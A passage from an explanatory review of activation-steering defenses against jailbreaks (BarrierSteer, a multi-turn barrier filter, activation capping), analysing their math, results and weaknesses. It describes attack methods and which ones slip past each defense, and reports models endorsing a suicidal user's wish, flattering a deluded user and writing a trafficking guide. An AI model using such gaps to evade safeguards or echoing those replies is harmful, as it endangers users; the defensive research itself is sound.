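| Current first coordinate | 1 | 3 |
| $b(h_t)$ | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Largest permitted change | −0.005 | −0.025 |
| Corrected first coordinate | −0.005 | 1.975 |
| Projection onto the region, for comparison | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first case the corrected state is well inside the region, and in the second it is still far outside. For a flat boundary, whenever BarrierSteer makes a correction, the result satisfies

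$$b(h'_t) = b(h_{t-1}) - \alpha\, b(h_t)$$

With a small $\alpha$, the corrected state is therefore only slightly safer than the previous one, because BarrierSteer mostly cancels movement away from the region and only weakly pulls the state back. If a state moves from 3 to 2 on its own, BarrierSteer doesn't correct it, because the state is already returning fast enough. With $\alpha = 1$, BarrierSteer would move the second state from 3 to −0.5 in a single step.

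The correction changes only the component along $g$. The other coordinates keep their values from the new token, so most of the information about that token remains.

### What the theorem promises

Tran and colleagues prove that their correction satisfies the barrier condition (Theorem 1). Under local assumptions, a state inside the learned region stays inside, and the violation of a state outside it shrinks by at least a factor of $e^{-\alpha}$ per step. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the guaranteed reduction is only about 1% per token, so halving the violation could take about 70 tokens. In the second example, the violation falls from 1.5 at the previous token to 1.475, which is consistent with this bound. Tran and colleagues note that one step may not bring a state back inside.

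BarrierSteer assumes that the barriers are smooth and that the hidden state after one token is close to its current position plus a movement. The barriers are smooth by design. The second assumption is more doubtful, because the states of neighboring tokens can be far apart, and when the boundary is curved, the gradient at $h_t$ may poorly predict how the barrier behaves at $h'_t$.

The comparison with a car also fails over several tokens. A car's next movement starts from its corrected position, but a language model computes the next token's layer-20 state from the layers below, which a correction at layer 20 doesn't reach. The correction can affect that state only by changing which token the model outputs. If the output is the same as it would have been without the correction, so is the next state. Small improvements at each token therefore needn't add up to a gradual return to the safe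 region.

Finally, the theorem guarantees safety only as the learned barriers define it. If they classify a harmful state as safe, BarrierSteer can satisfy every condition of the theorem and the model can still give a harmful answer. The evidence that BarrierSteer prevents harmful answers therefore has to come from experiments.

### Merging several barriers into one

A single barrier has a one-line formula, but with more barriers the solution has to take account of which ones are active. The paper gives a longer formula for two and relies on a numerical solver beyond that. In its default version, BarrierSteer avoids the problem by merging all the barriers into one:

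$$B(h) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\kappa\, b_k(h)}$$

This log-sum-exp formula is a smooth version of the minimum. $B$ is never larger than the smallest $b_k$, so a state with $B(h) \ge 0$ satisfies every barrier. However, $B$ can be lower than the smallest $b_k$ by up to $\ln K/\kappa$, which makes the merged barrier more conservative. Suppose two barriers have values of 0.1 and 0.3 at a given state. The merged value is almost exactly 0.1 with $\kappa = 100$, 0.087 with $\kappa = 10$, and −0.50 with $\kappa = 1$. In the last case, the merged barrier excludes the state even though it satisfies both original barriers.

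In the main experiments, with four barriers and $\kappa = 100$, the gap is at most 0.014, which is probably harmless.

### Results on prepared attacks

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on the 80 HarmBench requests they had kept out of training, using the same nine attack methods. They compared it with six other defenses: SaP, ReFT-r1, directional ablation, adding a fixed vector, Circuit Breaker (which trains an adapter to disrupt harmful internal states) and Self-Reminder (which adds safety reminders to the prompt).

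| Model | ASR, no defense | ASR, best other defense | ASR, BarrierSteer | XSTest refusals, no defense | XSTest refusals, BarrierSteer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.50% | 8.00% (SaP) | 0.00% | 28.00% | 32.00% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.19% | 20.25% (Self-Reminder) | 0.83% | 20.40% | 20.96% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.06% | 3.19% (directional ablation) | 1.28% | 41.60% | 43.36% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89% | 4.17% (ReFT-r1) | 0.66% | 27.60% | 29.44% |

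BarrierSteer has the lowest attack success rate on all four models, and it raises the refusal rate on harmless prompts by at most four percentage points. No other defense in the comparison comes close on both measures. MMLU accuracy falls by 1.7 points on Ministral-8B and hardly changes on the other three.

All nine attack methods in the test also supplied training data, so the test measures how well the barriers handle new requests that use familiar methods. On Gemma-2-9B, those nine methods never succeeded, but an adaptive attack that was not part of the training succeeded 53% of the time.

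The result also depends on the training run. On Ministral-8B, AutoDAN succeeded 6.50% of the time on average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 14.53. Four runs at 0% and one at 32.5% would give these figures. So a defender would probably get a barrier that stops nearly all of these attacks most of the time, and occasionally one that lets many through. Defenders should therefore test each barrier before using it.

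The strength $\alpha$ varies by model, although the paper's main text gives 0.01 for the whole table. The figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama match the appendix results for $\alpha = 0.1$. At 0.01, the average success rate on Ministral-8B is 8.57%, about ten times the headline figure. If the researchers picked the strengths after seeing the test results, the table's results are somewhat optimistic.

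On Qwen2-1.5B, accuracy on the GSM8K math problems falls from 24.94% to 12.95% with BarrierSteer, although Tran and colleagues describe performance on this test as maintained. The barriers may not be the cause, because accuracy is about the same with SaP (12.63%), directional ablation (13.12%), a fixed added vector (12.43%) and BarrierSteer at a tenth of the strength (13.03%). It would be odd for such different corrections to do equal damage, so a more likely cause is something the four methods share, such as the code that reads and overwrites hidden states or the way it formats the prompts. BarrierSteer's true effect on this model's math is still unknown.

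### Speed

On an H200 GPU with Qwen2-1.5B, BarrierSteer took 2.40 milliseconds for each token it corrected. SaP took 190.67 milliseconds with its usual 100 search steps and 139.97 with a single step. Merging the barriers saves BarrierSteer a lot of time, since solving the quadratic program numerically took 33.77 milliseconds. Merging also scales better, taking 8.84 milliseconds with 60 barriers, compared with 274.77 for the solver.

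Most of SaP's running time appears to be fixed overhead, although Tran and colleagues attribute its slowness to the search. In their measurements, going from 1 step to 100 adds only about 51 milliseconds, or half a millisecond per step, so almost all of the remaining 140 milliseconds must be overhead. Better code might remove much of it.

These times cover only tokens that trigger a correction. Over a full set of plain harmful requests, generation took 35.27 seconds without a defense, 39.44 seconds with BarrierSteer (12% more) and 102.05 seconds with SaP (189% more).

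### Fourteen barriers for fourteen kinds of harm

The formula can merge separately trained barriers, so a defender could add one for a newly discovered risk without retraining the rest. To test this, Tran and colleagues trained a barrier on Qwen2-1.5B for each of 14 categories in WildGuardMix, a large collection of harmful and harmless prompts. They then tried the barriers on 1,120 new prompts from all the categories.

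| Defense | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22.77% |
| One barrier (average of 14) | 4.74% |
| All 14, numerical solver | 1.82% |
| All 14, merged with $\kappa = 0.01$ | 0.86% |
| All 14, merged with $\kappa = 50$ | 7.59% |

Merging the barriers works very well here, but single barriers also work well outside their own categories. The defamation barrier alone cut the rate of harmful answers across all 14 categories to 2.95%, and the least effective of the 14 barriers cut it to 6.61%. Each barrier seems to have learned mostly general features of complying with harmful requests, and relatively little that is specific to its own category. That is good for safety, but it makes this a weak test of whether separate barriers can cover separate risks.

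The choice of $\kappa$ is a bigger problem. With 14 barriers and $\kappa = 0.01$, the gap $\ln K/\kappa$ is 264, so a state that all 14 barriers score as safe, at 1 each, gets a merged score of about −263. Unless the individual scores are in the hundreds, the formula treats every state it's applied to as a large violation and steers it accordingly. The experiment also used $\alpha = 1$, a strength at which the same model refused 77% of harmless XSTest prompts in the HarmBench experiments.

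With $\kappa$ from 2 to 50, where the merged barrier follows the true minimum more closely, 7.6% to 9.0% of answers were harmful, which is worse than with one barrier. Tran and colleagues explain that a small $\kappa$ takes more of the categories into account. This is probably part of the reason, since the numerical solver enforces all 14 barriers without the artificial gap and still gets 1.82%. But the size of the push could also explain the lower figure of 0.86%. Refusal rates on harmless prompts would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report any for this experiment.

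### Do the curves and the formula matter?

Tran and colleagues tested whether the boundary needs to curve by replacing each of the 14 networks with a linear probe, which gives a single flat boundary in the space of hidden states. Harmful answers rose from 0.86% to 2.89% with merging and from 1.82% to 8.87% with the solver. Curved boundaries are clearly better, but flat ones merged in the same way still remove 87% of the harmful answers. This comparison has the same problem with $\kappa$, so the solver result is probably the better guide to how much the curves contribute.

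A second experiment tested whether the benefit comes only from knowing when to intervene. On Gemma-2-9B, the researchers used the learned barriers only as a detector and applied a fixed correction whenever it fired. The attack success rate was 18.17% when the correction was adding a fixed vector and 12.50% when it was directional ablation, compared with 19.50% for no defense and 0.00% for BarrierSteer. The kind of correction therefore makes a large difference even with the same detector. The fixed vector is a weak baseline, though, because it hardly worked even when applied to every state (19.00%), and the researchers used it at only one strength.

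### Why SaP did so much worse in the re-run

On Ministral-8B, Chen and colleagues reported an average attack success rate of 3.25% for SaP, while Tran and colleagues measured 23.91%. These averages cover different attacks. Chen and colleagues included the adaptive attack, which Tran and colleagues replaced with PAP, an attack that tries to persuade the model. The averages in the table below are calculated from each group's results for the eight prepared attacks that both used.

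| Model | Original test, no defense | Original test, SaP | Re-run, no defense | Re-run, SaP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-8B | 50.2% | 1.7% | 53.7% | 25.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.0% | 0.05% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 18.5% | 0.8% | 25.5% | 5.5% |

On the same attacks, the gap for Ministral is wider than in the headline figures. On prepared attacks, SaP did worse in the re-run on all three models. It seemed to do better on Qwen2-1.5B only because the adaptive attack, which succeeded every time, had raised its original average to 11.81%.

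The attacks were about equally strong against undefended Ministral in both tests, so attack strength can't explain the gap for that model. Tran and colleagues suggest the gap arose because they tested on new requests, whereas the original test split the data by attack string, so the same request could appear in both training and testing. If this is the main reason, much of SaP's original success came from recognizing particular requests.

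The correction settings also differed. Chen and colleagues tuned the weights for each model. For example, they gave a term that pushes states deeper into the safe region a weight of 5,000 on Qwen2-1.5B and switched it off on Ministral-8B. The re-run used a weight of 0.0001 for every model. Tran and colleagues varied SaP's penalty weight only on Gemma-2-9B, which the original paper hadn't tested, so their test doesn't settle whether this difference matters.

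Ministral's incoherent answers in the original test may also explain part of its gap, because a gentler correction could leave more answers readable and therefore harmful. Running the original settings on the new split would separate these explanations. Until someone does that, the re-run is good evidence that SaP's original figures don't carry over to new requests, but weaker evidence of how far SaP falls behind BarrierSteer when both are well tuned.

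### A barrier for a whole conversation

The BarrierSteer experiments don't cover attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025) had already built a barrier for these attacks in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*. Their method, NBF-LLM, keeps its own summary of the conversation and blocks messages that would lead to harmful content, but it doesn't correct anything. Because it doesn't use the model's hidden states, it also works with models that the defender can reach only through a company's interface.

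An embedding model first turns each user message into a list of 768 numbers, $u_k$. A small network then updates the summary, $x_k = f(x_{k-1}, u_k)$, starting from zero. During training, a second network predicts the embedding of the chatbot's answer from $x_k$ and $u_k$, which forces the summary to retain relevant context. A third network uses the old summary and the new message to predict how harmful the answer will be, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its output is the probability of an unsafe score minus the probability of the most likely safe score. A negative output means safe, the opposite of BarrierSteer's convention. The filter blocks a message if the output is at least $-\eta$, where $\eta$ is a small threshold.

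The summary depends only on what the user has written, so the same filter can work with different chatbots. For the same reason, the filter can't detect whether the chatbot has already started to give harmful answers.

Hu and colleagues prove that a conversation stays safe if the output remains negative for every message the user could send next. Nobody can check every possible message, so they assume the messages in their training attacks are the worst possible. A new kind of attack can easily break that assumption.

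In one example from BarrierSteer, an attacker asks about heist films and gradually works towards instructions for a robbery. A question about how characters plan their heists scores −0.0010. The final request, for a full plan, scores only slightly higher, at 0.0002, and gets blocked. Raising $\eta$ from 0 to 0.001 would put the question about the films right at the limit.

On Llama-3-8B, BarrierSteer's filter reduced the success rate of ActorAttack, which approaches its target through related people and things, from 42.5% to 12.0% with $\eta = 0$ and to 4.0% with the stricter $\eta = 0.001$. Crescendo's success rate fell from 45.0% to 36.0% and 18.0% at the same settings. But the stricter setting also blocked many ordinary exam questions, which lowered MMLU accuracy to 46.65%, compared with 64.52% with $\eta = 0$ and 66.00% without the filter.

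In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (August 2026) independently tested the released filter with Llama-3.1-8B and $\eta = 0$ on 120 harmful requests and seven multi-turn attacks. The last column shows how much more effort each successful attack took than it did without a defense, counted in turns, attempts or search rounds depending on the attack.

| Attack | ASR, no defense | ASR, NBF-LLM | Effort per success |
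| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICON | 86.7% | 7.5% | 31.3 times |
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 7.5% | 6.5 times |
| AMA | 48.3% | 31.7% | 1.7 times |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 60.0% | 1.5 times |
| FITD | 80.8% | 74.2% | 1.2 times |
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 85.8% | 1.2 times |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3% | 87.4% | 1.1 times |
| Average | 74.9% | 50.6% | |

Miah and colleagues were promoting their own defense, but their figures agree quite well with the original ones where the two overlap. At $\eta = 0$, Crescendo lost about a fifth of its successes in both tests, and ActorAttack lost most of its successes. So the original results seem sound, and the low average comes mainly from attacks that Hu and colleagues hadn't tried.

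Whether the filter was trained on an attack doesn't explain how well it worked. It nearly stopped ICON, which hides requests inside authoritative-looking documents and wasn't in its training data, but it did little against Crescendo, which was. It did worst against X-Teaming and Chain-of-Attacks, which both automatically break a harmful task into smaller ones. Perhaps each piece is too harmless to push the score above zero.

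A stricter threshold would probably have stopped more of these attacks but worsened performance on ordinary questions, as the MMLU result shows. Even at $\eta = 0$, the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts that got a full answer fell from 93.2% to 82.5% on PHTest, though it barely changed on XSTest.

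## Activation capping: a floor on how Assistant-like the model is

The defenses described so far all learn their directions or boundaries from harmful requests or answers. Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues posted in January 2026 and presented at ICML that year, is instead based on the character a chatbot plays. Companies train their models to play a helpful AI assistant by default, a character the researchers call the Assistant, and persona prompts work by getting the model to play someone else. Capping keeps the hidden state from moving too far from the Assistant.

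### Computing the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up 275 roles with help from another language model, from editor and jester to ghost and hive. They wrote five system prompts for each role and 240 questions for the models to answer in every role, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work, which gives 1,200 responses per role.

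A judge model then sorted the responses by whether the model played the role fully, played it while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it. For each role with at least ten fully role-played responses, the researchers averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of those responses to get a role vector $r_i$. They also averaged the states from responses to the same questions with a neutral system prompt or none, which gives the default Assistant's mean state $a$. The Assistant Axis at each layer is the difference:

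$$a - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

Activation capping keeps the model in states that are Assistant-like enough. The procedure doesn't label anything as harmful or harmless, and it doesn't establish whether those states lead to safe answers.

Any two groups of responses have some difference in means, so the axis needs independent support. The best support comes from a principal component analysis of the role vectors, where the first component has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis at the middle layer of all three models. This component ranges from roles like consultant and analyst to roles like ghost and hermit. The default Assistant is very close to one extreme on it, but at intermediate positions on the next nine components. So the roles seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant.

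Pushing the state along the axis also changes which character the model plays. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked for its name, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When they also pushed its state away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Much stronger pushes made the models write in mystical, theatrical prose.

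The axis partly predates chat training. The researchers took two base models, which had learned only to continue text, pushed them towards the Assistant end of the axis, and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer religious callings. Much of the Assistant's character may therefore come from helpful people in the training text.

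### Raising the state to the floor

Let $v$ be the axis at some layer, rescaled to length 1, and let $\tau$ be the lowest acceptable component along it. Capping updates the state as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Despite its name, capping sets a floor. Its formula is the earlier one for projecting onto a region with one flat boundary, written differently. If a state is at or above the floor, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is below, the minimum is negative, and subtracting it adds the shortfall along $v$, which raises the component to exactly $\tau$ and leaves the rest of the state alone. Capping is therefore an exact projection, unlike any of the earlier defenses.

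Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. One likely reason is that each later layer adds to the state and can move it away from the Assistant again. They tried ranges of different widths and depths and settled on layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They report no capping results for Gemma.

### Which end the 25th percentile is counted from

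To choose $\tau$, the researchers projected 912,000 responses onto the axis and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the resulting values as floors. The 25th percentile best balanced reducing harmful answers with preserving the model's abilities.

These responses come from the 275 roles and 240 character traits, such as "calm" or "flippant", which system prompts either encouraged or discouraged. The total equals 760 sets of 1,200 responses, which would fit 275 sets for roles, 480 for traits and 5 for the default Assistant. If that is the breakdown, ordinary Assistant replies make up less than 1% of the calibration data.

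The number of responses a floor alters depends heavily on which end the percentile is counted from. Suppose 100 responses have components of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. If we count from the role-playing end, the 25th percentile is about 25, and a floor there would alter about a quarter of the responses. If we count from the Assistant end, the 25th percentile is about 75, and a floor there would alter about three quarters.

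Lu and colleagues don't say where they start, but three details point to the Assistant end:

- They place the average Assistant reply near the 25th percentile. On an axis built to point at the Assistant, it would be odd for three quarters of a mostly non-default collection to score higher than the Assistant does.
- In an appendix they call the 1st percentile stricter than the 25th. For a floor, this is true only when counting from the Assistant end.
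- The documentation for Lu and colleagues' code describes capping as preventing activations from exceeding a threshold. A ceiling along $-v$ is the same as a floor along $v$, and along $-v$ the lowest percentiles are the most Assistant-like. The code may simply store the direction reversed.

The floor therefore sits at about the average for ordinary Assistant replies, not at the bottom of their normal range, so capping probably alters ordinary replies often. The researchers don't report how often, but if replies are spread evenly around their average, about half have a mean component below the floor. Capping also acts on each token separately, so even a reply whose mean is above the floor may contain tokens that fall below it.

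A defender should expect capping to change some hidden states even in ordinary chats. Anthropic, the AI company where three of the five authors work, gives a different impression in its own summary, which describes capping as a light-touch method that intervenes only when activations drift beyond a normal range and leaves most behavior untouched. Behavior may indeed change little, because a state just below the floor gets only a small correction.

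### Results on persona jailbreaks

The main test used 1,100 pairings of a persona prompt with a harmful question, covering 44 kinds of harm. With the best settings, harmful responses fell by nearly 60% according to Lu and colleagues, and by roughly 50% according to Anthropic.

Both figures are relative. Without the defense, the jailbreaks succeed 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, so a 60% cut leaves success rates of 26% to 35%. Capping therefore makes persona jailbreaks much less reliable, but an attacker who tries a few personas would probably still succeed.

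Capping had little effect on scores on the four ability tests: MMLU Pro, GSM8K, IFEval (following precise instructions) and EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence). Some settings raised scores slightly, but these gains probably mean little, since Lu and colleagues found that switching the software used to run the models lowered scores by 2–3%.

There are two reasons to think the trade-off is somewhat worse than it looks. First, the researchers picked the percentile and layers by their scores on these same kinds of tests, then checked the chosen settings only on a handful of conversations. Second, the four tests leave out the abilities that capping seems most likely to harm, such as writing a villain's dialogue or staying in character in a game. They also don't measure over-refusal, which XSTest does.

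Lu and colleagues also capped along the first principal component instead of the Assistant Axis. This was less effective against jailbreaks in both models, even though the two directions are similar. Another reason they recommend the difference of means is that the first component needn't represent the Assistant in every model. It didn't clearly do so in the older Llama 3.1 70B.

### Drift without an attacker

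A model can also leave the Assistant character when nobody is trying to jailbreak it. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift. To study it, they had three other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The model's state mostly stayed in the Assistant's range during coding and writing conversations, but it moved well away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

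The model's position on the axis depends more on the latest user message than on its previous position, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual slide. The researchers turned 15,000 user messages into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and used them to predict the model's position in its next reply. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model near the Assistant. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its own experience moved it away.

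The state can therefore also move back toward the Assistant. In one conversation, a prompt cast Qwen as an information broker who deals in insider trading, and its component along the axis dropped. After several ordinary how-to questions, the component returned to the Assistant's range. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. With capping, it still accepted the role, but it refused harmful questions or suggested ethical alternatives from the start.

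To test whether capping helps with drift, Lu and colleagues replayed a few harmful conversations with the same user messages. In one, a user came to believe they were awakening Qwen's consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Uncapped Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", while capped Qwen discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and encouraged healthier behavior. In another, a distressed user became attached to Llama and began to express suicidal thoughts. Uncapped Llama endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind, while capped Llama recognized serious distress and suggested connecting with other people.

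These cases matter because nobody in them asks for anything forbidden, so a filter for harmful requests could easily miss them. But they are a few selected conversations with simulated or role-playing users, and they don't show how often capping works. Because the user messages were fixed, the replays also don't show how a person would have reacted to the capped model's different replies. The researchers don't claim that those replies are the best way to respond to someone at risk.

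The finding that coding keeps models stable may hold only for short chats. *ContextEcho* (2026) describes tests of persona drift in long coding-agent sessions, including one of 9,643 steps. It reports drift across 23 models from 10 organizations, though the amount of drift varied a lot. The tests measured behavior rather than hidden states, so they don't show whether the models moved along the Assistant Axis or whether capping would help.

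### How well distance from the Assistant predicts harm

Capping is based on the assumption that a model is more dangerous when it is far from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues tested this on 2,750 opening exchanges, each combining one of the 275 roles with one of ten harmless questions. They recorded the model's position on the axis during the first reply, then continued each exchange with 440 harmful questions and measured how often the model gave a harmful answer.

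The model tended to give more harmful answers at positions farther from the Assistant, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52), so a straight-line relationship with position accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. The particular role also matters a lot. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often.

Capping can still work even if most characters far from the Assistant are harmless, as long as the states it produces are safe. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, while models far from it sometimes did. The drawback is that capping also pulls harmless characters, such as angels, toward the Assistant.

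A harder problem is that raising a state to the floor doesn't turn it into an ordinary Assistant state. If an angel state and a demon state have the same component along $v$, capping adds the same vector to both, so the difference between them at that layer doesn't change. This may partly explain why many persona jailbreaks survive capping.

Some of Lu and colleagues' examples of pushing the state towards the Assistant, without capping, show how this could happen. One prompt cast Qwen as the head of a human trafficking network and asked how it identifies targets. The push removed the criminal voice and most of the detail, but the model still didn't refuse. It wrote a bland recruitment guide, in an assistant's tone, that mentioned finding vulnerable people.

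Other research suggests that the particular persona matters. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) covers a model fine-tuned to adopt an evil character. The model's activations had a larger component along an "evil" direction when persona jailbreaks succeeded than when direct harmful requests failed. A defender could set a ceiling along such a direction as well as a floor on Assistant-likeness, although a model trained to be evil may represent evil more distinctly than an ordinary one.

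There is some evidence that correcting two directions at once works better than correcting one. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a test in which 38.0% of role-play attacks succeeded when only refusal was strengthened, and 17.5% succeeded when the persona direction was also suppressed. The model in that test had a different architecture from Qwen and Llama, and its two directions pointed partly in opposite ways, with a cosine similarity of −0.30. In the two models tested that were transformers, like Qwen and Llama, the similarity was strongly positive (0.58 to 0.82), so the combined correction may not carry over to Qwen and Llama.

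### A floor set in English

Lu and colleagues computed the axis and its thresholds from English text. In November 2026, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris) tested whether they transfer to other languages. Yoo and colleagues translated 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions and computed a separate axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen 3 32B. The smaller sample was good enough for English, where the new axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the original.

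Across the other 30 languages, similarity to the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Noise explains only part of the low value for Swahili, because two separate Swahili runs agreed with each other at 0.886. Similarity was generally higher for languages with more text on the web:

| Share of web pages | Languages | Average similarity to the English axis | Distance from default to harmful state |
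| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 1% | 11 | 0.846 | 0.080 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 0.777 | 0.072 |
| Under 0.1% | 9 | 0.577 | 0.057 |

The last column shows how far the hidden state moved along the English axis, on average, when a persona jailbreak obtained a fully harmful answer. Yoo and colleagues express this distance as a fraction of the typical length of hidden states in each language. The column suggests that a smaller shift is enough for a jailbreak in languages with little text on the web, but it covers only eight languages, and the uncertainty ranges of the top and bottom rows overlap slightly.

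The threshold is a bigger problem than the direction. Yoo and colleagues compared the average default state in each language with the English floor for layers 46 to 53. Only English was above the floor. The other 30 languages were below it, and the shortfall tended to be larger for languages with less web text. Capping would therefore alter the average state of an ordinary reply in all 30, and push hardest in those the model has probably been trained on least. The result also fits a floor counted from the Assistant end, since a lenient floor would be unlikely to be above the default state in Spanish or German.

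The component can be low even when the model isn't playing another character. Shorter hidden states tend to have smaller components along any direction, and those in Qwen's middle layer have an average length of 123.2 in Greek and 183.8 in Chinese. Some of the shortfall may come from this difference in length.

The English direction still works reasonably well in other languages. Yoo and colleagues combined a well-known persona jailbreak with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. A strong push towards the Assistant cut the rate of clearly harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%. Using each language's own axis instead of the English one helped slightly with a weak push (1.8 percentage points), but had no clear advantage with stronger ones. A defender could therefore probably keep the English axis and set a separate floor for each language, which takes much less computation than finding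 31 axes.

Yoo and colleagues didn't run capping itself, so it is unclear how the English floor affects answers in Swahili or Tamil. It might make them safer or damage them, because it would push every reply towards the Assistant. They also relied on machine translation and model judges without checking either against native speakers. The link between web text and the default state's position also appeared in Gemma and Llama.

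### Other re-tests and untested models

Few other researchers have tested capping, and those who have mostly applied it to problems other than jailbreaks. *Social Priors* (2026) examines whether descriptions of AI users change how much a model trusts them, measured by how much money it would transfer. The difference in expected transfers between conditions was 2.263 with capping and 1.766 without it, so moving away from the Assistant doesn't seem to explain the effect. The transfers also changed under capping, which shows that the method can affect behavior unrelated to harm.

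A Manifund funding application, *assistant axis detection of persona drift in conditionally misaligned models*, reports a less favorable result. The applicants tried the published caps on versions of Qwen that fine-tuning had made misaligned, and even the most aggressive setting didn't reliably remove the bad behavior. They aren't confident that this counts against capping, because the axis and thresholds came from the original model and fine-tuning may have shifted both. Either way, a company that fine-tunes its model would need to recalibrate the floor or at least check it.

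The axis has worked better as a measuring tool. *Many Are My Names* (2026) computed a similar direction and used it to check sparse-autoencoder features that seemed to switch a model between the Assistant and other personas. Amplifying these features moved the model's state along the direction by more than the features' overlap with it would explain. The paper uses the direction only as a scale and doesn't assume it is the one true Assistant direction.

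Lu and colleagues think that a single straight direction is probably too simple to capture the Assistant's character, and that some of that character may be stored in the model's weights without appearing in its hidden states. They tested only dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and not mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights.

The same goes for models that reason at length before answering. The researchers switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, and the documentation for Lu and colleagues' code also recommends this. A model's reasoning may read differently from an Assistant's reply, so a floor calibrated on replies could alter much of the reasoning even when nothing is wrong.

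## How the regions are estimated and how far the estimates hold

The six defenses covered so far differ in the examples they learn from, the shape of the safe region and what they do to a state outside it.

| Defense | Examples used | Safe region | Layers | When it acts | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation Boundary Defense | 400 harmful prompts, plus one kind of attack for tuning | Box around the mean coordinate | A few, chosen by search | Always | Squeezes extreme coordinates |
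| Jailbreak Antidote | Harmless and plain harmful prompts | None, only a direction | Several | Always | Adds one fixed vector |
| JBShield | 30 harmless, 30 harmful and 30 jailbreak prompts per attack type | All states except those in both of two cones | Two | When the prompt's states lie in both cones | Fixed shifts along two directions |
| Safety Polytope | Text labeled safe or unsafe, including attacks | About 30 flat facets in a learned feature space | One | At any token that violates a facet | Searches for a nearby safe state |
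| BarrierSteer | About 2.75 million token states from answers to attacks | Four curved barriers | One | At any token that violates a barrier | Nearest permitted movement |
| Activation capping | Role-play and ordinary answers, without harm labels | Everything above a flat floor | 8 in Qwen, 16 in Llama | At any token below the floor | Exact projection |

Each design depends on an assumption about where jailbroken states are. Activation Boundary Defense (ABD) can work only if jailbroken states have unusually extreme coordinates, and Jailbreak Antidote can work only if they are just short of the states that lead to refusal. JBShield relies on the model still representing harm during an attack. Safety Polytope and BarrierSteer rely on new attacks producing answers from states similar to those behind answers to old attacks. Capping depends on harmful answers being rare near the Assistant.

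### The dispute over location

Papers from 2024 disagree about where jailbreaks move the model's state. *JailbreakLens* placed most jailbroken states among the harmless ones. The paper on EEG-Defender, a jailbreak detector, described a gradual move from the harmful group to the harmless group as the prompt passes through the layers. Shen and colleagues found a sudden change in the deeper layers, with jailbroken states ending up between the two groups. All three used about 60 to 100 prompts of each type.

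Gao and colleagues blame the small samples. They redrew the *JailbreakLens* plot with 5,000 harmless and harmful prompts instead of 100 per type. About half of the jailbroken states now fell among the harmful ones, and a straight line no longer separated harmful from harmless. When they redrew the EEG-Defender plot with 500 prompts per type instead of 60, the jailbroken states moved away from both groups.

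The larger plots contradict the originals, but they also differ from each other. In one, half of the jailbroken states are among the harmful ones, while in the other, the jailbroken states are separate from both groups. So sample size can't be the whole explanation. The studies also cover different attacks, models and layers, and any of these could affect where the jailbroken states appear.

Gao and colleagues' own collection of 32,507 prompts is also less varied than its size suggests. Its jailbreak prompts apply seven attack methods to the same 520 requests, so many share a request or a template. The sample is large enough to estimate fairly precisely where those seven methods put the states of Vicuna-7B, the only model in that analysis, but it is much weaker evidence about other methods or models.

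Two papers from 2026 make a single "jailbroken region" look unlikely. *TERM* plots seven attack families on Llama-3.1-8B alongside four sets of harmless prompts. The families occupy different regions, and some overlap with harmless prompts, including those in XSTest. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) plots the states of three small models that read both text and images. Attacks hidden in images formed fairly compact groups, but text attacks overlapped much more with harmless text.

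Separate clusters can still share a direction, as Ball and colleagues found for the jailbreaks that worked well. Suppose plain harmful requests sit at $(0, 0)$, one attack moves them to $(3, 2)$ and another moves them to $(3, -1)$. The two attack groups are 3 apart and would look like separate clusters in a plot. But the shifts have a cosine similarity of 0.61, and both add 3 along the first axis. A defender could undo that part of both attacks with a single vector, even though no small region contains both groups. The TERM researchers say that their plots can't show whether a shared safety direction exists.

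### What the plots can show

Most of this evidence consists of two- or three-dimensional plots. A principal component analysis (PCA) plot is a projection, which never moves points further apart. Two groups with a gap between them in the plot are therefore also separate in the full space.

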